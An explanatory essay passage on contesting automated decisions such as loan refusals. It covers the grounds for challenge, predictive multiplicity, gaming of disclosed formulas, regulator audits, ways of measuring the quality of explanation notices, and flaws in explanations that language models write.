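A person can hardly challenge a decision without knowing what might be wrong with it. Kerry Thornhill makes this point in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, an October 2026 comment on draft rules in Colorado. If an employer discloses only that it considered "employment information", a rejected applicant has nothing to investigate. If she learns instead that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check the record, ask whether the employer applied its requirement properly, or question what it inferred from her experience. Thornhill also wants the reviewer to have the power to change the decision, and the organisation to keep a record of what the reviewer considered.

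*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, May 2026) gives the most detailed account of what counts as a ground for challenging a decision. It compares a lender's decision with two better ones. A lender that could see the future would lend to exactly the people who will repay. Without foresight, the best a lender can do is work out each applicant's true chance of repaying from correct data, and lend if that chance is above a cut-off. A real lender has only a model's estimate of that chance, and its data may contain mistakes. A refusal can therefore be wrong either because the applicant would have repaid or because her true chance of repaying, based on correct data, was above the lender's own cut-off.

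Both tests judge the lender by its own aims. The researchers chose this approach because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender committed to its own standards should concede when someone shows that it has broken them. They accept that people can also object to the standards themselves, for example as discriminatory, but they don't address those objections.

Many scholars had hoped that ordinary explanations would give people grounds to challenge a decision. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Selbst and Barocas describe how people could find such grounds by comparing an explanation with their own sense of what is reasonable. For example, an applicant who learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances will suspect that the model is faulty.

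Freiesleben and colleagues prove that she can conclude less from this than she might think. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the lender would have accepted someone almost identical to her. If people so alike should get the same decision, the lender is wrong about one of them, but its mistake may have been accepting the other person rather than refusing her. Similarly, a model that rewards larger loan requests is probably wrong about some cases close to hers, but it could still be right about her. Her intuition may also be mistaken. For example, a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old can be very similar, but only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

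This shows that an odd explanation can be a good reason to investigate, but is not proof. The researchers agree that it can be a starting point, but argue that people need four things from the lender to go further.

| What the lender should provide | What it could reveal | In the applicant's case |
|---|---|---|
| How far equally good models disagree about her | The refusal depended on an arbitrary choice of model | 30 of 100 models would have accepted her |
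| The data it used about her | Some of the data are wrong | The missed payment belongs to someone else |
| A chance to try different data in the model | Correcting the data would change the result | Without the missed payment, she would score 460 |
| A chance to submit more evidence | Something the model ignores outweighs what it counts | She has paid her rent on time for six years |

### Equally accurate models that disagree

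The first item in the table concerns predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally accurate models make different predictions about the same person. Two models can each be right about 90% of borrowers but wrong about a different 10%. This happens because developers make many choices that the data can't settle. Some are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training.

Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with machine learning. It trains 100 models on the same past loans, changing only the random number that starts the training, and all of them perform about equally well. Seventy would refuse the applicant and 30 would accept her. The lender happens to use one of the 70, so she might have got her loan if it had used a different random number.

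Freiesleben and colleagues use such a split to calculate a minimum risk of error. If her data justify a loan, the 70 models that refuse her are wrong, and if they don't, the 30 that accept her are wrong. So a lender that picks a model at random has at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong. The calculation assumes that her data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer one model to another.

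This is a strong reason to look at her case again, but the 30% is the risk in picking a model at random, before anyone knows which one the lender will use, not the chance that her refusal was wrong. If her data don't justify a loan, all 70 refusals are correct. All 100 models could also agree and be wrong.

The split doesn't settle what the lender should do next either. Accepting everyone on whom the models disagree would amount to lowering the cut-off. It seems sensible to have a person review those cases instead, particularly when the models' estimates differ widely. If all the estimates are close to the cut-off, the applicant may simply be borderline. If some are far above it and others far below, the lender's data don't reveal much about people like her.

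The researchers want lenders to choose the comparison models at random and without using the applicant's data, so that a lender can't pick a set that agrees with it. Training these models costs money, and each would have to meet the same legal standards as the model in use.

### Wrong data and new evidence

Mistakes in the data are the most familiar ground for a challenge. A lender may hold an old address, a duplicated debt, or a court record about another person with the same name. Applicants usually know only the information they supplied, so they need to see the rest. Freiesleben and colleagues treat wrong data as a ground for overturning a decision only if correcting it would change the result, so applicants also need to try the corrected data in the model.

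New evidence is different because it can overturn a refusal even if the lender's data are correct and its model is good. The researchers compare this with a professor accusing a student of cheating. The student can produce early drafts and handwritten notes, which a fair professor would consider, but a model can't consider drafts if it was never designed to. The loan applicant might likewise offer her record of paying rent, which the scorecard ignores.

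The researchers prove that a decision-maker with more information makes no more mistakes on average, as long as it makes the best possible use of that information. But the proof compares having the extra information about everyone with having it about no one. In practice, people will send the evidence that helps them and leave out the rest. The lender also has no model of how much six years of rent payments should count, so a person has to judge, and applicants who argue well may do better than equally reliable applicants who don't. People have always had to weigh such evidence, so this doesn't defeat the proposal, but the value of a right to submit evidence depends on how well the evidence is reviewed.

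Freiesleben and colleagues think Europeans arguably have a right to all four things already. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people express their point of view, and under Recital 71, organisations should correct inaccurate data and reduce the risk of errors. Their reading goes well beyond what the CJEU required in CK's case.

Researchers have tested in an experiment whether a chance to contest a decision makes people think it is fairer. On this view, though, the chance is valuable because it helps correct mistakes.

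### Justification instead of explanation

All four things help the applicant show that the lender misapplied its own standards, but they don't oblige the lender to defend those standards. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that a borrower needs a justification, and that a technical explanation often can't provide one.

The argument rests on an older distinction in philosophy between how people arrive at a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge may form a view on a hunch but has to give legal reasons for the judgment. Tools such as SHAP describe how a model arrived at its result. Górski wants lenders also to give reasons based on legal, procedural and social norms, and interprets the EU's rights to explanation broadly enough to require this. Without such reasons, Górski thinks, a lender can formally comply with the rules without telling the borrower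 anything she can use.

In credit, the law already sets some of these norms. The revised Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about a person's finances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. A justification under this standard would have to explain why one missed payment is relevant to a loan of this size. The applicant could reply that the missed payment was for a small bill six years ago. She would have much less to argue with if she were told only that missed payments lowered her score by 40 points.

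Selbst and Barocas reach the related conclusion that people need to know why a model follows the rule it does, which requires a record of the choices developers made when they built the model. Machine-learning models often rely on patterns that don't match anyone's intuitions, so people can know exactly what rule a model follows and still be unable to tell whether it is a good one.

A lender asked for a justification can write a good one for a decision it made on other grounds. The false letter about five years of credit history, for example, gave a reason that sounded sensible. A justification is worth having only if it defends the factors the model actually used, so the lender must first find out what they were. Justification can therefore add to an accurate technical explanation but can't replace it.

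### The error that a counterfactual hides

Suppose once more that the missed payment isn't the applicant's. The lender, relying on its incorrect record, writes to her: "With a debt ratio of 20%, you would have got the loan." This is accurate, specific and easy to understand, and she can act on it. She starts trying to cut her repayments from 12 thousand a year to 6 thousand.

If the lender corrected the record, she would still fail, but she would need only 20 more points instead of 60. A debt ratio of 33% would then bring her to 481. To reach it, she would have to cut her repayments by about 2,000 a year, roughly a third of the cut she is now attempting. She could not learn any of this from the lender's letter.

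Wachter and colleagues had expected counterfactuals to help people find mistakes. Under the GDPR, people can have wrong data corrected, but an organisation doesn't have to say which records most influenced a decision, so someone might have to check tens of thousands of items to find an error. A counterfactual about income at least gives them a reason to check the income data. But the software looks for the smallest change that reverses the result, so it can easily leave out a wrong record that only contributes to a refusal. Removing the applicant's missed payment wouldn't reverse the refusal on its own, and the combinations of changes that include it are larger than a change in the debt ratio alone.

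Under the test proposed by Freiesleben and colleagues, she would also have no ground for overturning the decision, because correcting the mistake wouldn't change it. But suppose she reduces her debt ratio to 33% for other reasons and applies again. With the false record still on file, she would score 441 instead of 481 and be refused because of the mistake. It could also count against her with every other lender that buys the same record.

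People should therefore have a right to correct their data even if the correction would not reverse today's decision. The lender could serve both purposes with a slightly longer letter: "We counted one missed payment against you. If our record is right, you would need a debt ratio of 20% or less to get this loan. If it is wrong, tell us, and you would need a ratio of 33% or less."

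## Fifth view: disclosure should be limited

On this view, the lender should send the applicant a short, accurate notice and keep the details of its scoring to itself, or show them only to a regulator. Lenders have obvious reasons to like this idea, but the best case for it comes from economics and is based on the interests of applicants. If people can use a published formula to get loans they won't repay, the lender has to recover its losses by charging more or refusing more people, which harms honest applicants even if they never read the explanation.

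### How applicants can game a score

Suppose the lender also gives 2 points for each thousand in an applicant's savings account, because people with savings have tended to repay. A higher score earns a bigger loan, so each extra point is worth 1 to an applicant. If the lender publishes this weight, people can borrow money from a relative and deposit it just before they apply. This raises their score without making them more likely to repay.

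Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, model this kind of gaming. In their model, people change their behaviour until a further change would cost them more than it gains. Raising a balance by m thousand costs ½ × c × m², where c is low for people who find it easy. The best increase is then:

m = weight ÷ c

Imagine a reliable borrower who has 10 thousand in savings and a c of 1, and an unreliable borrower who has only 4 thousand but whose rich relatives bring c down to 0.1. The lender sees these balances, in thousands:

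| Points per thousand of savings | Reliable borrower | Unreliable borrower |
|---|---|---|
| 2, kept secret | 10 | 4 |
| 2, published | 12 | 24 |
| 0.5, published | 10.5 | 9 |

Publishing the weight of 2 makes the unreliable borrower look like the better risk. This happens because the borrowers differ in c, so the score partly measures whether a borrower has rich relatives. If both found it equally easy to raise their balances, both balances would rise by the same amount and the lender could still tell who had more savings.

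The last row shows the researchers' remedy. When balances carry less weight, people have less reason to move money around, so their balances remain informative even though everyone knows the formula. A lender can therefore prepare for disclosure by estimating how easily people can change each factor and usually giving less weight to those that are easy to change.

Companies more often keep the formula secret and retrain the model when it stops working. In one of the researchers' simulations, a model that the company kept retraining never stabilized, swinging between relying heavily on the most easily changed factor and almost ignoring it. Secrecy can also fail, and the researchers cite a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out how a phone-based lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in a day.

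But disclosure can also be expensive. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), cites a case in Colombia where local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for a public programme. The manipulation that followed cost the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget.

### What transparency cost in Kenya

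Björkegren and colleagues measured the loss from disclosure in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, where many people borrow through apps that score them on how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid small weekly rewards instead.

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) first paid people to change one behaviour at a time, to find out how easy each was to change. Payment affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as it affected the number of people they called during working hours. The researchers then offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people whose phone use led the app to guess that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. Some participants learned only which trait the app was looking for. Others also saw the payment formula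 in plain words and could move sliders to see how much different behaviour would earn (online appendix).

People who saw the formula usually changed their behaviour in the direction it rewarded, while those who had to guess it mostly changed theirs in the wrong direction. The next table gives the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid with accurate information about them.

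| Formula | What participants knew | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The trait only | $3.78 |
| Standard | The trait and the formula | $4.64 (23% higher) |
| Designed to withstand gaming | The trait and the formula | $4.13 (9.3% higher) |

Disclosure therefore caused a loss, but redesigning the formula removed more than half of it. The 9.3% is an estimate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The results also combine several traits, and for income alone, the difference between the two published formulas could easily be due to chance.

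Lenders that score phone use have good reason to take this seriously. It is less worrying for the invented lender, because applicants can't add twelve years to their credit history at will, the way they can send more texts. The formulas in the experiment were also weak to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income.

The experiment also compared full disclosure with almost none, so it is evidence about the letter proposed under the third view, which discloses every weight. No participant received just a list of reasons, such as "debt ratio, missed payments". Such a list would be much harder to exploit.

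### When the company gains and applicants lose

Fair Isaac, the company behind a widely used American credit score, keeps its exact formula secret to make it harder to game. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) show in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* that a company can sometimes gain by revealing its formula, even if applicants then game it as much as they can.

Their model concerns an employer that wants to hire able people but can't observe ability directly, so it looks at education and at a trait that merely tends to go with ability, such as wearing glasses. Education makes people better at the job and takes able people less effort. Anyone can copy the trait with almost no effort once they know it counts.

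Suppose a job is worth 10 thousand to whoever gets it, and 90% of able applicants wear glasses, compared with 10% of the others. A training course costs able applicants 4 thousand and the others 12 thousand. While the formula is secret, the employer hires people with glasses. An able applicant then has a 90% chance of the job, worth 9 thousand on average. Taking the course would leave them with at most 10 − 4 = 6 thousand, so they don't take it.

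When the employer publishes its formula, everyone buys glasses, so the glasses stop being informative. The employer then hires only people who have taken the course, and because only able applicants find the course worth the cost, it gets exactly the workers it wants. The able applicants end up with 6 thousand instead of 9 thousand, and the others lose their small chance of a job.

Publishing the formula doesn't always hurt applicants. If both groups can afford the course, everyone may take it and get hired, and the employer gains too if the course improves their work enough. But in most cases where the employer did better with a published formula, applicants did better with a secret one, and vice versa, so more information doesn't always help the people who receive it.

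The model is also limited as an argument for secrecy because it counts only jobs and costs. Under the secret formula, the employer rejects one in ten able applicants for not wearing glasses. Those applicants would have excellent grounds for complaint if they knew, but the model assigns no value to being able to complain. An employer that had to reveal such a factor might also be too embarrassed to use it.

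### Gaming and real improvement

Reacting to a formula isn't necessarily cheating. If the applicant pays off half her debts because she knows the debt ratio counts, she gets the loan and becomes a safer borrower. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a published formula can encourage this kind of effort rather than gaming.

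Their main example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. Studying improves both marks, cheating improves only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet improves only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 3 marks to each, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 4 marks to one. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If both count equally, studying adds 6 marks in total and cheating or copying adds 4, so a student who wants a good grade will study.

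Now suppose each trick adds 7 marks an hour. Half an hour on each adds 3.5 marks to both pieces of work, which is more than an hour of studying would add to either. The teacher can't fix this by changing the weights, because any formula that rewards higher marks will reward the tricks more than studying.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an evaluator can encourage the effort it wants unless people could do better by shifting that effort into something else. If any formula would work, a simple weighted sum will too, so the evaluator can use a scorecard.

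The applicant could lower her debt ratio by paying off debts or by spreading the same debts over more years. Both improve her score equally, but spreading the debts is easier. If the lender also counted the total she owes, paying off debts would help her on two factors and spreading them on only one. This wouldn't stop every trick, since she could replace a bank loan with one from her brother that no credit bureau knows about. Still, a lender worried about gaming can sometimes improve its formula instead of hiding it.

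Secrecy also discourages useful effort. A loan applicant can't aim for a debt ratio of 20% if she doesn't know it would get her the loan. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secret criteria tend to leak as people observe the decisions, which gives insiders an advantage over everyone else.

Their model assumes that people understand the formula and always want a higher score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends it to pass-or-fail decisions, in which people do just enough to be fairly sure of passing. This is closer to the applicant's position, since she needs 480 points and gains nothing from 500. The paper also allows for people who only partly know the formula or how the factors affect one another.

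### Explaining the model to a regulator instead

A lender could give detailed information to a regulator who can use it without passing it on to people who might game the model. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies how this might work when the model is too complicated for even the regulator to understand fully.

In their setup, the regulator sees a simple summary of how a few variables affect the model's scores. The regulator limits what the summary may show, and the lender is free to design the rest of the model. The choice of variables therefore matters. Suppose an employer's model scores applicants on whether they have a degree and whether there are gaps in their CVs. A summary that covers only degrees may describe most of the differences in scores but not show that the gaps count mainly against women.

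The researchers compare two ways of choosing the variables. A general summary uses those that best describe the model's scores overall, while a targeted summary uses those most closely related to the regulator's concern. In one test, the concern was that minority applicants would get fewer approvals. The researchers trained a model with more than 500 variables on over 200,000 American credit records and measured the gap in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants.

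| What the regulator does | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| Sets no limits | 4.5 percentage points |
| Allows only a simple, fully transparent model | 3.5 points |
| Allows a complex model and checks a general summary | 0.9 points |
| Allows a complex model and checks a targeted summary | Close to 0 |

In this test, the simple, fully transparent model left a larger gap between the groups than the complex ones did, and it predicted repayment considerably less accurately. This seriously challenges the idea, held by some supporters of the second and third views, that lenders should use only models they can fully explain. But the researchers also prove that, in their theoretical model, the regulator should prefer simple lending models when its disagreement with the lender is harder to describe than the scoring rule the regulator would itself choose.

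Unlike individuals, auditors can also compare thousands of decisions and so detect discrimination that no single notice would reveal. They have the expertise to question a lender's methods, and they can keep trade secrets confidential. Edwards and Veale, who had doubted that individuals could police complicated systems, ask in the subtitle of *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) whether the law should move from a right to an explanation to a "right to better decisions".

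But an audit of the lender's model won't reveal that a missed payment on the applicant's record belongs to someone else. The model may treat missed payments sensibly, and only she knows that she never missed one. A targeted summary also works only if the regulator knows what to worry about and has the staff and the will to check, which is doubtful in the United States since the CFPB cut back its enforcement. The case for audits is strong, but it is a poor reason to withhold from the applicant the facts about her.

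### Attention and unwelcome information

Even information that nobody can exploit takes effort to read. In focus groups for the Kenyan experiment, people had trouble with decimals and complicated arithmetic, so the researchers rounded the numbers. They also limited each formula to three behaviours so that people could read it on a small screen. A lender that uses 500 variables cannot do this. If it lists them all, the applicant may overlook the one line that wrongly says she missed a payment.

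This is a good argument for a short notice, but not for secrecy. The lender can put the main reasons at the top and the formula on another page, so only people who want the formula need to read it.

A different worry is that people may react badly to what they learn. In *Information as a double-edged sword*, Langer, König and Fitili (2017) asked 120 German students to imagine applying for a job and then watch a video of a computer-generated character interviewing an applicant. Half had learned only that a virtual character would conduct the interview. The other half had also read that the program could analyse eye movements, gestures and voice, use signals such as pitch to infer personality, and mirror the applicant's behaviour to seem more human.

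The students who read more felt better informed and thought the company treated applicants more openly. They also rated the procedure slightly fairer, though this could be chance. But they found the company no more attractive as an employer, and both groups rated it about 2.8 out of 5. The researchers' analysis suggests that feeling informed and openly treated made the company more appealing, but something else about the information offset this by making it less so.

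This is weaker evidence for limiting disclosure than it may seem, because the extra information did not make the company less appealing overall. The idea that two effects cancelled out also depends on correlations between the students' own ratings. And the longer text both described and defended the technology, so the experiment can't show which part put people off.

More importantly, what applicants are told shouldn't depend on whether it makes the employer less appealing. People who learn that a computer will judge their personality from their voice may have good reasons to like the company less, and some may decide not to apply. An employer that hides the analysis to avoid this reaction puts its own interests ahead of theirs.

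### Cost, feasibility and trade secrets

Businesses also object that disclosure is expensive, sometimes impossible, and helpful to competitors. Crenshaw (2026) made all three objections for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in comments on Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions.

The complaint about cost is partly about timing. The rules take effect on 1 January 2027, but companies will see the final version only shortly before. The Chamber wants companies to have at least twelve months after publication to prepare, or a phased start, and criticises Colorado for not estimating the cost of compliance. These requests are reasonable, but they mostly support delaying the duties or estimating their cost, and a delay would leave people without explanations in the meantime. Federal law has also required lenders to give reasons for half a century, so the cost is hardly new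 to them.

The Chamber objects that companies can't feasibly name every source of a person's data, including the sources that supplied their own suppliers. It would prefer companies to disclose categories, such as "consumer reporting agencies" or "public records". Tracing data through several brokers may be very hard, but a category won't help the applicant correct the false record of a missed payment, because she needs to know which company holds it. The Chamber's fallback proposal, to limit disclosure to sources that supplied the company directly, is better. It would at least give her somewhere to start, provided the lender had to name those sources.

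The Chamber also wants Colorado to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as a cut-off, because these tools exercise no discretion. A company with a scorecard like the invented lender's could argue that the scorecard is exempt. Yet someone at the company chose the weights and the pass mark, and an applicant may want to question those choices.

Under the draft rules, people who ask for their data would also get their final score or ranking. The Chamber warns that this could expose trade secrets, because competitors and fraudsters could use the scores to work out how a model operates. It wants companies to disclose only the categories of data behind the scores.

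The Chamber is right about the invented scorecard. The formula has five unknown numbers (the starting 500 points and the four weights), so five applicants with sufficiently different data could find them all by comparing their scores. Reconstructing a model with hundreds of interacting variables would take far more people and work. The risk is therefore greatest for simple formulas, which probably contain the least that needs to be kept secret.

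A lender that wants to protect its formula can send the kind of counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. Each explanation reveals only one combination of facts that would lead to approval, so a competitor would need many of them to reconstruct a complicated model. If someone needs more information, a court or regulator can examine the formula and decide how much to release, as EU law already provides.

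American lenders that rely on a credit bureau's score already have to disclose it to applicants they refuse, so there is precedent for disclosing scores. A score can also help applicants plan. Someone who scored 479 might qualify next month by paying off a small debt, while someone who scored 420 needs a longer plan. A list of data categories would look the same to both.

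## How completeness, specificity and comprehensibility are measured, and whether they conflict

A lender or regulator needs a way to check whether a notice is good enough, whichever of the five views it adopts. Researchers have developed measures for every quality of an explanation, and the scorecard is simple enough that we can try most of them on it by hand.

### Completeness

The simplest method is a checklist. An auditor lists what a notice should contain and counts the items it includes. A list for the scorecard might have six: the factors, the applicant's figure for each, the weights, the pass mark, her score, and how to report a mistake. The notice "Debt ratio, missed payments" includes none of these in full, since it gives only two of the four factors. The letter proposed under the third view includes all but the last.

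Two auditors using a checklist will usually agree on whether an explanation includes an item. But a checklist gives every item equal importance, and an applicant with a false record may need the instructions for reporting a mistake more than the weights. An auditor can also tick "gives the weights" without checking that the weights are right.

Another method is to calculate how much of the result the disclosed factors account for. Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant loses 4 points on income, 42 on her debt ratio and 24 on missed payments, for a total of 70. A notice that lists the debt ratio and missed payments covers 66 of those 70 points, or 94%.

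That figure depends on how it is calculated. She also gains 5 points for her credit history, which leaves her 65 points behind overall, so the 66 points covered by the notice are more than 100% of her shortfall. Compared with all applicants, she loses 56 points, of which her debt ratio accounts for 6 and her missed payment for none, so the same notice covers 11%. A lender that reports such a figure should therefore name the comparison group.

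The calculation also makes sense only if the factors add up to the result. Under many rules for public benefits, any one of several facts is enough for a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for American public housing whose net assets exceed the $100,000 limit and who also own a home they could live in. A language model correctly explained that the assets ruled the family out, but it didn't mention the home. If the family brought its assets below the limit and applied again, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

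Arunkumar therefore tests whether changing the facts in the explanation, but not what the person is applying for, could reverse the decision. When several reasons each justify a refusal on their own, an explanation passes only if it mentions at least one changeable fact from every reason. The family's explanation would have to mention both its assets and its home.

### Fidelity

Researchers often measure fidelity as the share of cases in which the explanation and the model agree. Suppose the lender switches to a complicated model and builds a simple one to explain it. If the two models reach the same decision on 950 of 1,000 past applications, the fidelity is 95%. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use an average of this kind in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*.

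A high average doesn't guarantee that the explanation agrees with the scorecard in any one applicant's case, because she may be among the 50. Even if the two agree on her refusal, the explanation may still be wrong. The invented rule that borrowers need five years of credit history would also refuse her, but the scorecard contains no such rule.

Other measures test the stated reasons by changing the data:

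- *Sufficiency* keeps only the listed factors, removes everything else, and checks how far the model still supports the same result.
- *Comprehensiveness* removes the listed factors and checks how much the model's support for the result drops.
- *Infidelity* checks how badly the importance scores in an explanation predict the changes in the model's output when the data change.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

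Their credit example helps to show why. A short credit history and heavy use of credit limits add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 by themselves, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so if the lender's notice gives the two highest-ranked reasons, it lists late payments and inquiries. The next table compares that notice with another.

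| Notice | Risk that the listed factors produce without the others | Risk that disappears if the listed factors are put right |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, credit inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Credit history, late payments | 3 | 7 |

The Shapley notice does better on sufficiency, while the other does better on comprehensiveness. The difference could matter to someone whose use of credit was misreported. Correcting that record would lower her risk score by 4, more than correcting either of the factors in the Shapley notice, but the Shapley notice gives her no reason to check the record.

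Testing factors one at a time can also miss factors that matter. If either of two bad facts is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on what the notice is for, so for American credit notices they favour comparing a refused applicant with people near the standard for approval.

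This is sensible, but it lets a lender choose whichever measure makes its software look best. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring lenders to choose a measure and justify it before they see the results.

### Specificity

An auditor can test specificity by changing one person's data and checking whether the notice changes too. Suppose the applicant's debt ratio were 26%, the average among people who only just passed. She would score 462 and still fail, but the ratio would no longer count against her in that comparison. The notice should change from "debt ratio, missed payments" to "missed payments, income". A form letter that cites "your credit profile" would not change.

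The auditor has to choose the changes carefully. If the applicant's debt ratio rises from 40% to 41%, it is still the main reason, so the list of reasons shouldn't change. Software can also insert each applicant's name and figures into a standard letter, so the letters differ without giving anyone a reason. It therefore also helps to change something irrelevant, such as the applicant's first name, and check that the reasons stay the same.

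This requires access to the lender's software. Outsiders who have only the notices must rely on raters, who sort the stated reasons using written rules. The categories might be no reason, a broad area such as "credit history", a factor such as "missed payments", and a factor with the person's own figure. The results can depend heavily on where the rules set the boundaries between categories, as they did in Brandes's study of online platforms.

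Raters also need to agree with each other more often than they would by luck. Suppose two raters each call 80% of notices vague. If they labelled notices at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, they have covered half the distance between 68% and perfect agreement. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, is then 0.5:

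Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Even perfect agreement shows only that the raters read the notices the same way. They would all call "missed payments" specific, even in a letter to someone who has never missed a payment.

### Comprehensibility

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from the length of its words and sentences. One of the most common is the Flesch reading ease formula:

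206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

Higher scores mean easier text, and most prose falls between 0 and 100. "Excessive obligations in relation to income", a reason on one of Regulation B's sample forms, has six words and 14 syllables:

206.835 − (1.015 × 6) − (84.6 × 14 ÷ 6) ≈ 3

"Your debts are too high for your income" has eight words and nine syllables, and scores about 104 on the Flesch reading ease formula. This second version is plainly better, but Flesch designed the formula for longer passages, and its scores for single sentences are erratic. One extra syllable would lower this sentence's score by more than 10 points.

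The formula also does not measure meaning. The same eight words in reverse order would still score 104, and the false notice "We lend only to people who own their homes" scores about 94. An applicant could not learn from either sentence about debts what level of debt would pass.

A better test is to ask people to use a notice, for example to predict whether someone else would get the loan, spot a mistake in the lender's records, or choose a plan that would get them approved next time. Different notices work best for different tasks, even when the reader understands every word.

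| Notice | Predict another applicant's result | Spot the false missed payment | Choose a plan that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Debt ratio, missed payments." | No | Yes | No |
| "With a debt ratio of 20%, you would have got the loan." | Only for someone otherwise like her | No | Yes |
| The full formula with her own figures | Yes, with arithmetic | Yes | Yes, with arithmetic |

A lender that tested only whether people could choose a plan might pick the counterfactual explanation and never learn that it hides errors. Tests with real readers would also show how many people can do the arithmetic. But they cost more than applying a formula, and volunteers imagining that they were refused a loan may read less carefully than people who need the money.

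### Whether the qualities conflict

In the 2013 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, 17 people listened to songs that a program had recommended and read explanations of why it chose them. The researchers varied soundness, their word for fidelity, by describing either the real model, which combined 100 decision trees, or a simpler imitation. The simplest used a single feature, such as loudness. They varied completeness by changing how many kinds of information people got, such as an overview of the whole process.

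Each person's understanding score was the number of correct statements about the program minus the number of wrong ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Explanation | Understanding | Whether it seemed worth the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Three of the four best scores | Yes |
| Complete but unsound | Second-best average | Yes, more than any other version |
| Medium on both | Mostly among the lowest scores | Much less |
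| Sound but incomplete | Among the lowest scores | Much less |

The researchers had expected the fullest explanation to overwhelm people and the medium one to work best. The result suggests that completeness and comprehensibility can support each other, perhaps because people struggle to interpret an accurate detail without an overview of the process.

Detail still had drawbacks. People who read about the real model expressed uncertainty or asked for more information roughly twice as often as the others. They also looked at the overview less, apparently because they were focused on the detailed pages. Everyone at some point assumed the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though one page listed everything it could use.

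Only four or five people read each version, so the experiment's results are tentative. Kulesza and colleagues suggested that if people don't find a full explanation worth the effort, designers should reduce soundness and keep completeness, but this advice suits loans poorly. A misleading explanation of why a song was chosen does little harm, whereas a refused borrower could spend a year fixing a factor that never mattered. Participants seem to have sensed the problem, since the three lowest trust ratings all came from people who read the complete but unsound version.

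More recent work points to a conflict between accuracy and plain language. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), researchers trained a language model to explain mortgage decisions. Training it first to get the decisions right made its explanations to consumers harder to read and less polite. A second round of training, on tone, lowered the average reading level to about sixth grade in American schools, below the target of eighth grade. Consumers rated the retrained model's explanations higher on all seven qualities in the survey. So the conflict was not permanent, although neither reading levels nor ratings show that people understood the decisions.

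Brevity can also conflict with consistency. Of the ten explanation methods that Sovrano and colleagues rated, the three that scored highest for brevity all got the lowest mark for stability. A refusal may have several short explanations, and these methods can give different ones to similar people.

The scorecard largely escapes these conflicts, and the main cost of sending the full formula is a longer letter.

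### Layered notices

A layered notice, suggested under the fifth view as a remedy for length, puts the main reasons first and the details on another page. Kulesza and colleagues similarly suggested starting with the concrete reasons for one result and letting people open the general account on demand. They had found that people seldom referred to the overview, but half of those who did described the recommendation process correctly, a larger share than for any other page.

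The lender's first page might read:

"We refused your loan mainly because debt repayments take 40% of your income and our records show a missed payment. If you have never missed a payment, tell us. If our records are right, you would qualify with repayments at 20% of your income."

The second page would contain the formula, the pass mark and her score.

An auditor has to measure each page of a layered notice separately, because a checklist would give the notice full marks even if nobody opened the second page. The lender could count how many people open that page. Many won't, so anything an applicant needs to spot a mistake belongs on the first page. The experiment by Kulesza and colleagues suggests why a layered notice might help, but they didn't test one.

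### Explanations written by language models

Lenders with complicated models can now use a language model to write the letter explaining a decision. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe the usual process. Software calculates Shapley values for one person, picks the factors with the largest effects, and passes them to the language model along with the person's data and instructions. One resulting letter compared the 48-month repayment period the applicant had requested with the average of around 18 months for approved applicants, which few people could have worked out from a table of Shapley values.

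Fluent letters can be wrong, however. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system to predict loan defaults and used a small language model to explain its results. In one case they audited, the model's explanation described three of four factors as raising the risk when the calculations had them lowering it, even though the prompt had included the correct directions.

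The calculations were also unreliable. Two methods, SHAP and LIME, shared eight of their ten most important factors but ranked them quite differently. Income raised the calculated risk for about half of the people and lowered it for the rest. A reader would have had no way to tell that the letter was backwards, though one bad letter from a very small model doesn't show how often larger models make this mistake.

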